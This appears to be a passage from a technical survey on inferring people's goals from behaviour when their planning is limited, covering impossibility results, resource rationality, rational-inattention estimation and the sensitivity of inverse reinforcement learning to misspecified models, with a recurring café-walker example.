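Most of this evidence comes from small puzzles with short lists of possible goals. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) uses more natural scenes, in which people judge plans for handling building blocks. Its model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.88, so close matches are possible outside grids, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of allowing for mental effort. Inverse-planning models of human judgement usually account only for physical effort. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds the discomfort of doing something that doesn't suit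 a relationship, but still leaves out mental effort.

Researchers could test whether people take the effort of planning into account by doubling the value of everything in the café example and asking them to judge the walker again. If people think she has a fixed limit on planning, doubling the values should not change their judgement when she passes by. If they become more confident that she prefers the further café, they think she can adjust how much she plans.

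## Can goals and planning limits be learned together without assuming the limits?

An observer cannot learn both the walker's goals and her planning limits from her behaviour without assuming something about how she plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and the result holds however much behaviour the observer sees. People who judge her goals start with some idea of how people think. Methods that infer a planning budget or depth also start with an assumption, for example that she searches a few steps ahead and then does the best she can. Researchers in the two fields that Rawat and Rust survey avoid the problem by assuming that people choose rationally.

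### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. The observer sees only the policy π and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

Suppose the walker has two actions at a corner, turning and going straight on, and she goes straight on. At least three pairs explain this:

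| Planner | Reward for turning | Reward for going straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: goes straight on whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

A friend who believes the first explanation will leave her alone. One who believes the second will steer her into the side street, and one who believes the third has no reason to do either.

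The indifferent planner would also go straight on if turning were worth 100. The theorem's proof needs only this kind of planner. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and follows the policy, so every reward function fits. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Everitt and co-workers that, whatever a helper does, under at least one of these reward functions it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper could.

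### Why more tasks do not help

When an observer knows that an agent plans perfectly, watching it do new tasks narrows down what it wants. For instance, moving the cafés would show whether the walker is going for the coffee or for the street. Some ambiguity can remain even when the observer knows how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much remains for each of the most common models of behaviour.

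New tasks cannot separate a perfect planner from a perverse one with the opposite reward function, because the two minus signs cancel in every task. Even if the observer put the good café in plain view or doubled the value of everything, both explanations would predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in situations nobody has seen, and the three explanations still fit.

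### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A few extra instructions can turn a program for the true pair into a program for any of the three pairs above. The new program runs the true planner on the true reward function to get the policy. It then adds a planner that always follows this policy, or a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. If the true pair takes a million symbols and the extra instructions take 200, none of the three pairs needs more than 1,000,200 symbols. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward function takes even fewer extra instructions, so we can hardly use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

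Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is probably much more complicated than the other three, because it has to separate every bias from every taste. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to include the size of this effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and may change their minds.

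This last step is a conjecture. The true pair is surely complicated, but so is the behaviour it produces, and the argument holds only if there is a much shorter way to produce the same behaviour. If there isn't, the true pair could be the simplest, but the reversed pair would still be only a few symbols longer.

Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores rewards takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the three simple pairs, but not mixtures of them. In one mixture, the planner ignores rewards in half of all situations, and the reward function rewards whatever the agent does in the other half.

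Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible planning. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals, so people must share some such assumptions.

### What does resource rationality rule out?

Resource rationality is one such assumption, and it rules out perverse planners. Suppose the walker visits 20 streets, each with a good café on one side and a bad one on the other. The good café is on the left in half of the streets, and she goes to the good one in all 20. A perverse planner who wanted bad coffee would do the same, but a resource-rational walker who wanted bad coffee would do better to turn left every time without thinking, however hard she found planning, because she would then get bad coffee in half of the streets.

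More tasks therefore help once the observer makes this assumption. A single left turn could be a habit that reveals nothing about her taste, but habit could not explain 20 correct choices. This works only if her cost of thinking stays the same from street to street.

However, resource rationality doesn't rule out the other two explanations. A perfect planner who gets a reward for whatever she does is resource-rational if thinking takes her no effort. To exclude this explanation, the observer has to limit what the reward can depend on, for example to the coffee and the distance. A reward of zero everywhere also fits what she does, so the observer has to assume that the walker wants something.

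Mistaken beliefs can also make opposite goals look alike. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls, so the player with the better hand takes the money. Calling makes sense if she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have that pair. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has concluded from his confidence that he does have it.

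An observer who could look inside Alice's decision process would see whether she estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. Watching her play when she knows what Bob holds would also help, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret such behaviour already make many assumptions.

They also briefly consider resource rationality as a source of assumptions about planners. In theory, an observer could explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved. They object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it requires people's goals to match what evolution selected for. The second objection is weaker if people learned to plan while pursuing their own goals.

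### High cost or low interest?

Even a resource-rational observer can't recover the size of the rewards and the cost of thinking separately, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which way of thinking is best. If thinking would gain the walker 1 and costs 1.5, she walks on, and she does the same if it would gain her 10 and costs 15, so her choices can reveal only the ratio. In a Boltzmann model, the observer also can't separate the amount of random error from the overall scale of rewards and costs, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward and cost.

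To tell whether the walker finds thinking very unpleasant or cares little about better coffee, the observer needs to compare both with something else she cares about, such as walking distance. Suppose she would walk up to w extra blocks for better coffee, and thinking about where the side streets lead is as unpleasant to her as walking k blocks. She believes there is a one-in-four chance that they lead to a café with better coffee, no further away than the ordinary café ahead. She should think about the side streets if w/4 is greater than k. The next table compares three walkers.

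| Situation | w = 4, k = 1.5 | w = 2, k = 0.75 | w = 2, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | Walks on | Walks on | Walks on |
| Better coffee is worth twice as much | Thinks | Thinks | Walks on |
| Thinking is half as difficult | Thinks | Thinks | Walks on |
| Better café in plain view, three extra blocks away | Goes there | Doesn't go | Doesn't go |

On an ordinary walk, all three walkers behave the same way. Changing the stakes or the difficulty identifies the third, whose cost of thinking is higher relative to her interest in coffee. It can't separate the first two, because w is the same multiple of k for both. To separate them, the observer needs to see whether each will walk farther for coffee in a task that requires no thought.

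If a fourth walker disliked thinking, walking and bad coffee each twice as much as the first walker does, the two would behave identically in every test. This ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting what either will do, but it matters to someone deciding which of them to help.

Comparing several agents with the same goal can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a method for inferring a shared reward function and each expert's discount factor. In a small test task with two experts, for each pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward function fitted the experts' behaviour exactly. About 40% of these reward functions did not work well in new tasks. With the full set of experts, only the true discount factors fitted.

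### Estimating the cost of information from choices

Economists have worked out more precisely what variation an observer needs. In their rational inattention models, each unit of information costs the agent λ. In Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, the observer can calculate λ from how strongly choices respond to a value that the agent had to find out:

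λ = (change in value) / (change in the log of the odds of choosing the option)

Suppose the quality of the coffee at a side-street café varies from day to day. When it is worth 2 more than the coffee on the main road, the walker goes there half the time. When it is worth 6 more, she goes three-quarters of the time. The increase of 4 in value raises her odds of going there from 1 to 3, so λ is 4 / log 3, or about 3.6. In units half as large, the same increase would be 8 and λ would be about 7.3. The observer therefore has to choose a unit of value before estimating λ, which is the ratio problem again.

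The calculation works even if the walker's expectations about the coffee are wrong, as long as they are the same on both kinds of day. It doesn't work if information is so hard to get that she learns nothing, because she then goes to whichever café seemed better beforehand, whatever the coffee is like that day. Kristensen and Zhu also find that an observer can learn very little without "exclusion restrictions", which require some observable feature to affect one unknown but not the others.

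Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, uses two such features, the pay and the clarity of the task description, to study workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. A worker knows the pay but has to make an effort to find out how well the task would suit her. The pay changes what the task is worth to her, and the clarity of the description changes how much effort she needs to make. The method assumes that neither feature is related to workers' personal tastes, and that some descriptions make it almost effortless to find out how well a task would suit them.

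When a description tells workers everything they need to know, the lowest pay they will accept varies because their tastes vary. When it's hard to find out more, they rely more on the pay, and these lowest acceptable amounts become more alike. Wang uses this difference to calculate the cost of information:

λ = (1 − δ²V) / (2δC)

Here V is the variance of the pay at which workers switch to accepting the task, δ is how much a dollar is worth to them, and C measures how this switching point varies together with the log-odds of accepting at that pay. The 1 is the variance of workers' tastes, which Wang fixes to set the unit of value.

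Suppose V is 4 when information is free, so that λ is 0. Then δ must be 0.5. If V falls to 2 for tasks with vague descriptions, and C is 2.5, then λ is 0.2. A dollar is worth δ, or 0.5, so each unit of information costs the worker the equivalent of 0.2/0.5 dollars, or 40 cents.

Wang's estimated information costs were lowest, and close to zero, when the description specified both what to do and how much work there was. At the estimated costs, workers took an average of 2.6% of the tasks. The model predicts this would rise to 8.9% if the costs were halved and to 12.9% if they were zero. An observer who assumed that workers already knew everything would therefore mistake much of their inaction for dislike of the tasks.

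These figures are predictions from the model, and they assume that description clarity has no other effect on what a task is worth. Employers who write clear descriptions might also be better to work for, and some of the apparent cost of information would then reflect a preference for those employers.

### Can a neural network learn how someone plans?

Before this work in economics, machine-learning researchers tried to learn the planner from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who explains this as impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. In fact, students underestimate how long papers take, but an observer can't list every such bias in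 advance.

Shah and colleagues used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can change how it plans. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network first learns to reproduce the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards. The observer then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in other tasks until its output matches what the person did.
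- **The person is close to optimal.** The network first learns to plan from simulated perfect planners. The observer then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests of both methods used simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. One agent planned perfectly and one looked only a few steps ahead. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. The last two misjudged whether their moves would work, one being overconfident and the other underconfident. Each of the six also had a version that chose its actions with Boltzmann noise.

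Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring how much of the maximum true reward this plan earned. The table gives averages calculated from their results. The method in the last row uses an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour instead of the network.

| How the observer models planning | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
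|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect planners | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts near-optimal, then adapts | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. When Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on perfect planners from the second method, its score fell from 86% to about 3%. We would expect such a failure from the impossibility theorem, because without this training nothing stops the network from learning a perverse planner or one that ignores rewards.

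Shah and colleagues thought the gains were small compared with the losses from using a network that plans only approximately. When the agent planned perfectly, the exact model earned 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 88.5%. But the exact model earned only 8.7% when the same agent had Boltzmann noise, so their explanation fits the agents without noise much better than those with it.

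The table also suggests that much of the benefit came from coping with noise. For the agents without noise, a network that assumed perfect planning did as well on average as the two that learned. The results for the noisy hyperbolic discounters were the clearest sign that a network had learned a bias. The network that learned from known rewards scored about 99% for both, while the one that assumed Boltzmann planning scored 77% or less. For the short-sighted agent without noise, whose limit is most like a planning limit, the network that learned from known rewards scored 81%, slightly below the 83% for the one that assumed perfect planning.

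The first method also used 7,000 tasks with known rewards, far more than an observer could expect to collect from one person. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. One example is the inference-budget model of Jacob and colleagues, which assumes how the agent searches and learns only how long the agent searches.

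In later work that estimated only β, Ghosal and colleagues point out that a bias may affect some kinds of evidence and not others. A robot that can tell which kinds are unaffected can ask for those. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may demonstrate a poor route but still recognise a better one when she sees the two side by side.

### What if the agent is still learning?

Shah and colleagues' methods require a person to keep planning the same way, but people get better with practice. The walker may pass the good café in her first week because she hasn't tried it, but go there every day by the end of the year.

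These changes can be evidence of what an agent wants. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the agent's policies and looks for a reward function that explains each improvement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the agent's actions, but assumes that the agent improves by a particular algorithm and that the observer knows its learning rate. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) uses Bayesian inference and first explores it with simulated people whose learning process and rewards are known.

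Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer under more general assumptions. They consider two kinds of learner. One is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. Suppose each café visit is worth between 0 and 1 to the walker. If she has lost a total of 20 after 400 visits and 100 after 10,000, her average loss per visit has fallen from 0.05 to 0.01.

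The observer can learn which café is best for such a learner by guessing that it is the one she visited last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that someone who always followed this guess would lose at most 1 more in total than the learner does, so at most 21 over the first 400 visits. If there are many situations, the observer remembers her last action in each one, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

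But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other options. Suppose she always goes to café A. She may value only A, or she may like all the cafés equally, and in either case she has lost nothing. Any estimate will be wrong by a fixed amount under at least one of these explanations, so the total error can grow in proportion to the number of visits. If A closed, the observer wouldn't know whether B would be a good substitute. They also prove that no method can guarantee accurate predictions of how often a Boltzmann agent with the same rewards would choose each option.

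The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that become accurate over time. Because she keeps choosing every option sometimes, her choices reveal how she values all of them. The observer counts how often she has chosen each one and calculates

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) × log(visits to A / visits to B)

If she has gone to A three times as often as B, the difference is 1.10 when β is 1 and 0.55 when β is 2. Unless the observer knows β in advance, it can therefore recover the rewards only up to an unknown scale.

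Her early visits make this estimate less accurate, because she chose them before she knew what the cafés were like, but they matter less as she makes more visits. If her own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The bound on the error is looser when she rarely chooses some option. In tasks with many situations, the guarantee gives less weight to those she has rarely been in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for predicting her choice probabilities, but have not proved it.

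Both kinds of learner eventually stop making systematic errors, so using them to model people adds another assumption about how people plan. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a perfect Boltzmann agent would have to estimate every value correctly, and they leave learners with human limits to future work. If the walker never looks more than two turnings ahead, she may miss the near café every day for years. Her average loss then never shrinks, so the guarantee for no-regret learners doesn't apply. An observer who assumed her latest choice was her favourite would be wrong every time.

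## How accurate must the observer's model of the limits be?

An observer's assumptions about how the walker plans will never be exactly right. If she looks two turnings ahead and the observer thinks she looks three, the inferred reward could be slightly or completely wrong. Researchers have used simulations and proofs to find out which to expect. Their answers seem to conflict, mostly because they allow for different kinds of error.

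### Can a bias make an agent easier to read?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan describe biases as changes to a single calculation, the Bellman update:

V_new(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V_old(s′) ]

A perfect planner starts with a guess at the value of every state, such as zero, and uses this formula to improve it. After one update, the values include rewards one step away. After two, they include rewards two steps away, and with enough updates they settle at V\*. Changing one part of the formula gives a biased planner:

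- Stopping after h updates gives an agent that looks only h steps ahead.
- Lowering γ gives an impatient agent.
- Replacing the maximum with an average that favours better actions gives a Boltzmann agent.
- Changing r can give an agent that minds losses more than it enjoys gains.
- Changing p gives an agent that misjudges what will happen. An optimist, for example, multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

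In one simulation, an agent walks on a small grid of ice with two rewards, each worth up to 4. It sometimes slips sideways, and falling into a hole subtracts 10. On some squares, a perfect planner moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't learn from that move which reward it prefers. An optimist with ω = 3.16 treats the risk of falling as negligible and heads for the larger reward, so its move shows the observer which one it prefers.

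Random error can be informative for the same reason. Suppose one option is worth θ > 0 and the other is worth 0. A perfect planner always takes the first, whatever the value of θ. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% of the time if θ is 2, so an observer who knows β and sees enough choices can work out θ.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver joining a lane between two cars, with four possible levels of concern for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way at every level. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned typically gave the true reward function a probability of 50% for a three-step driver, 44% for a five-step driver and 25% for a seven-step driver, the same as guessing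 among the four levels.

In 20 small random tasks, every kind of bias except loss aversion made the agent's rewards easier to infer than a perfect planner's when the bias was set to some particular strength. Many other strengths made the rewards harder to infer. The comparison uses the best strength for each bias, but nobody can choose how biased a real person is.

### What if the observer has the wrong bias in mind?

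These advantages disappear when the observer misunderstands the bias. In another ice-grid example, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead can see only the reward at the bottom, so it goes there whatever the reward at the top is worth. A Boltzmann observer assumes the agent knew about both rewards and concludes that the bottom one can't be worth much less than the top one. Across the random tasks, wrongly assuming Boltzmann error worsened inference far more than changing from one correctly modelled bias to another did.

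The model did not have to be exact, though. In many cases, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann error. An observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann error.

That is encouraging on average, but a small error can still matter in a particular task. Suppose the walker looks two turnings ahead and the observer thinks she looks three. On most streets this makes no difference, but when the good café is exactly three turnings away, the observer thinks she saw it and walked past, and draws the same wrong conclusion as an observer who assumes perfect planning.

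### When do small errors stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for conditions under which a better model of the agent guarantees a better estimate of the reward. Their observer chooses the reward parameters θ that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the agent's real behaviour:

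KL = Σ P(a) log [ P(a) / P_model(a) ], over all actions a

If someone takes the better of two options 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026.

Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, an observer can infer a very wrong reward no matter how closely the agent follows the observer's model. They construct an agent that follows the model except that it greatly overvalues actions in tiny ranges around the exact ones in the observer's data. In one example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers, but overvalues numbers almost equal to 1. An observer who sees it pick 1 concludes that it prefers high numbers. The range is so narrow that the agent would hardly ever pick from it, and Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

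Their good news is a bound on the average squared error in the inferred parameters:

E[ (inferred θ − true θ)² ] ≤ (2/c) × KL

The divergence is an average over the states the agent visits. Because the bound is on the squared error, the observer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the error the bound allows.

The bound requires that only one reward function fits the data best. It also requires "strong log-concavity", which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere by at least c, so the curve has at most one peak and no flat stretches.

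A small c makes the bound loose. For a Boltzmann model of two options with β = 1 and θ between 0 and 3, c is at most 0.045, so the bound is at least 44 times the divergence. In the example with 80% and 70%, the bound allows a typical error of 1.1 or more, while the actual error is 0.54. If θ can be as high as 5, the bound is at least 300 times the divergence.

Some sensible agents also violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A resource-rational walker can also violate it if she considers the side streets only when better coffee is worth enough to her. Her chance of turning is then constant below that threshold and jumps once it is reached. The guarantee therefore may not apply to the agents for which an observer would most want it.

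One study tested how errors in the inferred reward relate to the divergence between an agent and the observer's model of it. In three grid tasks, the observer had to infer how much a goal was worth. Some simulated agents underestimated the risk of slipping, while others discounted the future too heavily. In a spacecraft-landing game, the observer had to infer where the agent was trying to land. Some agents misjudged how the craft would respond to its engines, and others were still learning to fly. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

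The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the observer models that mixed this program with near-perfect play in varying proportions. The error shrank as the models became more like the imitation program, with no sudden failures.

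However, the observer estimated only one number in each of these tests, and the better models contained more of the behaviour they were meant to explain. A researcher who adds a theory of planning limits to a model can't be sure that each change brings it closer to real behaviour.

### What if the agent misjudges what its actions will do?

An agent that leaves a wall or a notch out of its construal plans with the wrong transition probabilities. To show how much an observer risks by ignoring this, Rane and colleagues use a bound from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*:

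loss ≤ [ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × mismatch

R_max is the largest absolute reward. For each action in each state, the absolute differences between the two sets of outcome probabilities add up to a total, and the mismatch is the largest of these totals. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and can't be more than 2.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90 times the mismatch. The discounted rewards add up to between −10 and 10, so the values of two policies differ by at most 20. Once the mismatch is above 20/90, or about 0.22, the bound exceeds any possible loss and gives the observer no information.

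A mismatch of 0.22 is a shift of only 11 percentage points from one outcome to another. An agent that overlooks a notch expects to stay put where it would actually move, so the mismatch is close to 2 and the bound is close to 180. A single overlooked notch makes the bound this large, even if the notch is far from the agent's route.

Rane and colleagues and Viano and colleagues both call the bound tight, but the loss in the original paper's example is well below it. In the example, an expert chooses an action that usually leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, but one time in ten it fails and the reward is −1 on every later step. The learner's version of the action never fails, but because the learner copies how often the expert visited each state, it deliberately goes to the bad state one time in ten. The mismatch is 0.2 and the learner loses 1.8, which is 9 times the mismatch. The bound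 is 18, which is 90 times the mismatch. The example therefore proves that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can reach the bound.

In the original theorem, the expert acts in a world with different transition probabilities from the learner's, as if their cars handled differently. An agent with a construal acts in the real world but plans with a simplified version of it. The theorem also limits how much reward the learner loses, not how wrong its inferred reward function is. The notch mazes are therefore better evidence than the theorem's bound that ignoring construals leads to wrong conclusions about goals.

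### Which errors can inverse reinforcement learning tolerate?

Skalse and Abate ask which wrong models still lead to the right reward function. Their first paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classes an inferred reward function as either equivalent to the true one or not equivalent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is 0 if the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

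An observer who assumes perfect planning can't tolerate any error in that assumption. A Boltzmann observer can still recover the right ranking however wrong its β is, but it can't tolerate any other error.

Skalse and Abate also consider a less demanding standard, which requires only that the inferred reward function have the same best policies as the true one. A Boltzmann observer meets this standard for any agent that takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Agents with many kinds of random error satisfy that condition. An agent with limited search like the one in the two mazes does not, because it prefers orange but nearly always goes to blue in the hard maze.

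Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be much more harmful. Even an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more in the inferred reward, which means the inferred reward may be almost unrelated to the true one.

Suppose the walker's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. The observer could infer that she gains 910 when she reaches a corner and loses 1,000 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, these amounts cancel, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so this reward function explains her behaviour as well as one with no reward at the corner. But a helper who uses it with her real discount factor calculates that passing the corner gains her 910 − 900 = 10, and sends her there instead of to the café. Larger amounts would make the error larger.

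This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that a small error in the discount factor leads to a small divergence and therefore, under their conditions, to a small error in the reward. The results differ because Hong and colleagues limit what the reward function can contain. They require that only one reward function fits best, which excludes pairs of amounts that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this requirement rarely holds in practice, but they agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their own negative results. An observer who assumes that the walker cares only about coffee and distance would never infer a gain of 910 at a street corner, but this restriction helps only if it doesn't exclude what she wants.

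They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward. Doubling every reward can change the parameters greatly without changing the ranking of policies. Reversing a very weak preference barely changes the parameters, although it reverses the ranking.

Weak preferences also explain their result that no continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to every small change in what the agent does. Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 values one café 0.004 more than another, so it goes there 50.1% of the time. If that figure drops to 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. This is the largest possible error on their scale, but an agent that followed the wrong preference would lose only 0.004.

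All these results are about the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions can show that a model isn't robust. They show that an observer can't rely on a nearly correct model alone, but not how often such a model fails.

### One model, several models or a set of rewards?

An observer who is unsure how the agent plans could consider several theories and give more weight to those that better predict the agent's behaviour. In the café example, the observer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the walker had unusual taste. Suppose the observer also starts out considering the four theories of planning from that example equally likely.

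| Theory of planning | Chance of this walk | Weight after the walk | Belief in unusual taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10% | 9% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 11% | 11% | 86% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.25 | 32% | 29% | 23% |
| Resource-rational | 55% | 51% | 18% |
| Weighted average | – | – | 34% |

The average is much closer to the bottom two theories because the walk is less surprising under them. Averaging is also safer than choosing one theory at random, which could leave the observer certain of something false.

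The accuracy required depends on what the observer will do with the answer. If mentioning the near café gains the walker 4 when she has ordinary taste and annoys her by 0.5 when her taste is unusual, a friend should mention it unless the probability of unusual taste is above 89%. Only the theory of perfect planning gives a probability that high, so the friend doesn't need to know which of the other theories is right.

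Rane and colleagues' inference about construals averages in the same way, but over two possible construals instead of four theories.

Averaging works less well when every theory on the list is wrong. With enough data, the theory that predicts behaviour best gets nearly all the weight, and the observer becomes confident in that theory's conclusions about goals. Adding more theories doesn't always help, because no data can distinguish a planner that perfectly maximises a reward function from one that perfectly minimises its opposite.

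An observer can instead prepare for the worst case. Viano and colleagues designed a learner that looks for a policy that works under a range of transition probabilities. During training, an imaginary opponent sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In simulated grids, this learner did better than a standard one as the mismatch grew, but sometimes slightly worse when the mismatch was small. Its performance also depends on the width of the range. If the range is too narrow, the learner's losses grow with the mismatch as before, and if it is too wide, the learner is more cautious than it needs to be.

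Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid choosing a theory of error at all. Their observer only states, for each agent, the most reward that the agent could be losing through imperfect behaviour:

(best possible return under r) − (agent's return under r) ≤ ε

The observer keeps every reward function r that satisfies this for every agent.

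Suppose the observer assumes that the walker loses at most 4 by going to the further café. The set of possible reward functions then includes every one under which the near café is worth up to 4 more to her than the further one, and every one under which she prefers the further café. Now suppose someone with the same taste as the walker goes to the near café and loses at most 1 by doing so. The further café can then be worth at most 1 more than the near one. This rules out the unusual taste, under which the further café is worth 4 more.

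Each new agent either shrinks the set of reward functions or leaves it unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set can come close to containing only reward functions under which the truly best behaviour is best, even if no agent behaves nearly perfectly, as long as the agents' mistakes are varied enough. They also construct cases in which their method becomes arbitrarily accurate, while a method based on random error and another based on ranking the agents both keep making a large error.

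These guarantees require the stated bounds to be true. If the observer assumes that the walker loses at most 2, but she loses 4 under her real taste, the set excludes that taste and no further data will restore it. A bound that is too generous is safer but rules out fewer reward functions. The set also includes a reward function that values everything equally. To act on the results, the observer still needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions.

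A resource-rational model puts a bound on the loss the walker expects from not thinking, but not on her loss on a particular street. In the café example, the cost of thinking is 1.5, so she skips it only if she expects to lose no more than 1.5, but on this street she loses 4. If she is right that one street in four hides a better café, her average loss over many streets is 1, which is within the bound of 1.5.

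The observer still needs to know which tasks are hard. In the two-maze example, if the observer uses the same positive bound on loss for both mazes, some of the remaining reward functions favour orange and others favour blue. If the observer allows loss only in the hard maze, every remaining reward function values orange at least as much as blue.
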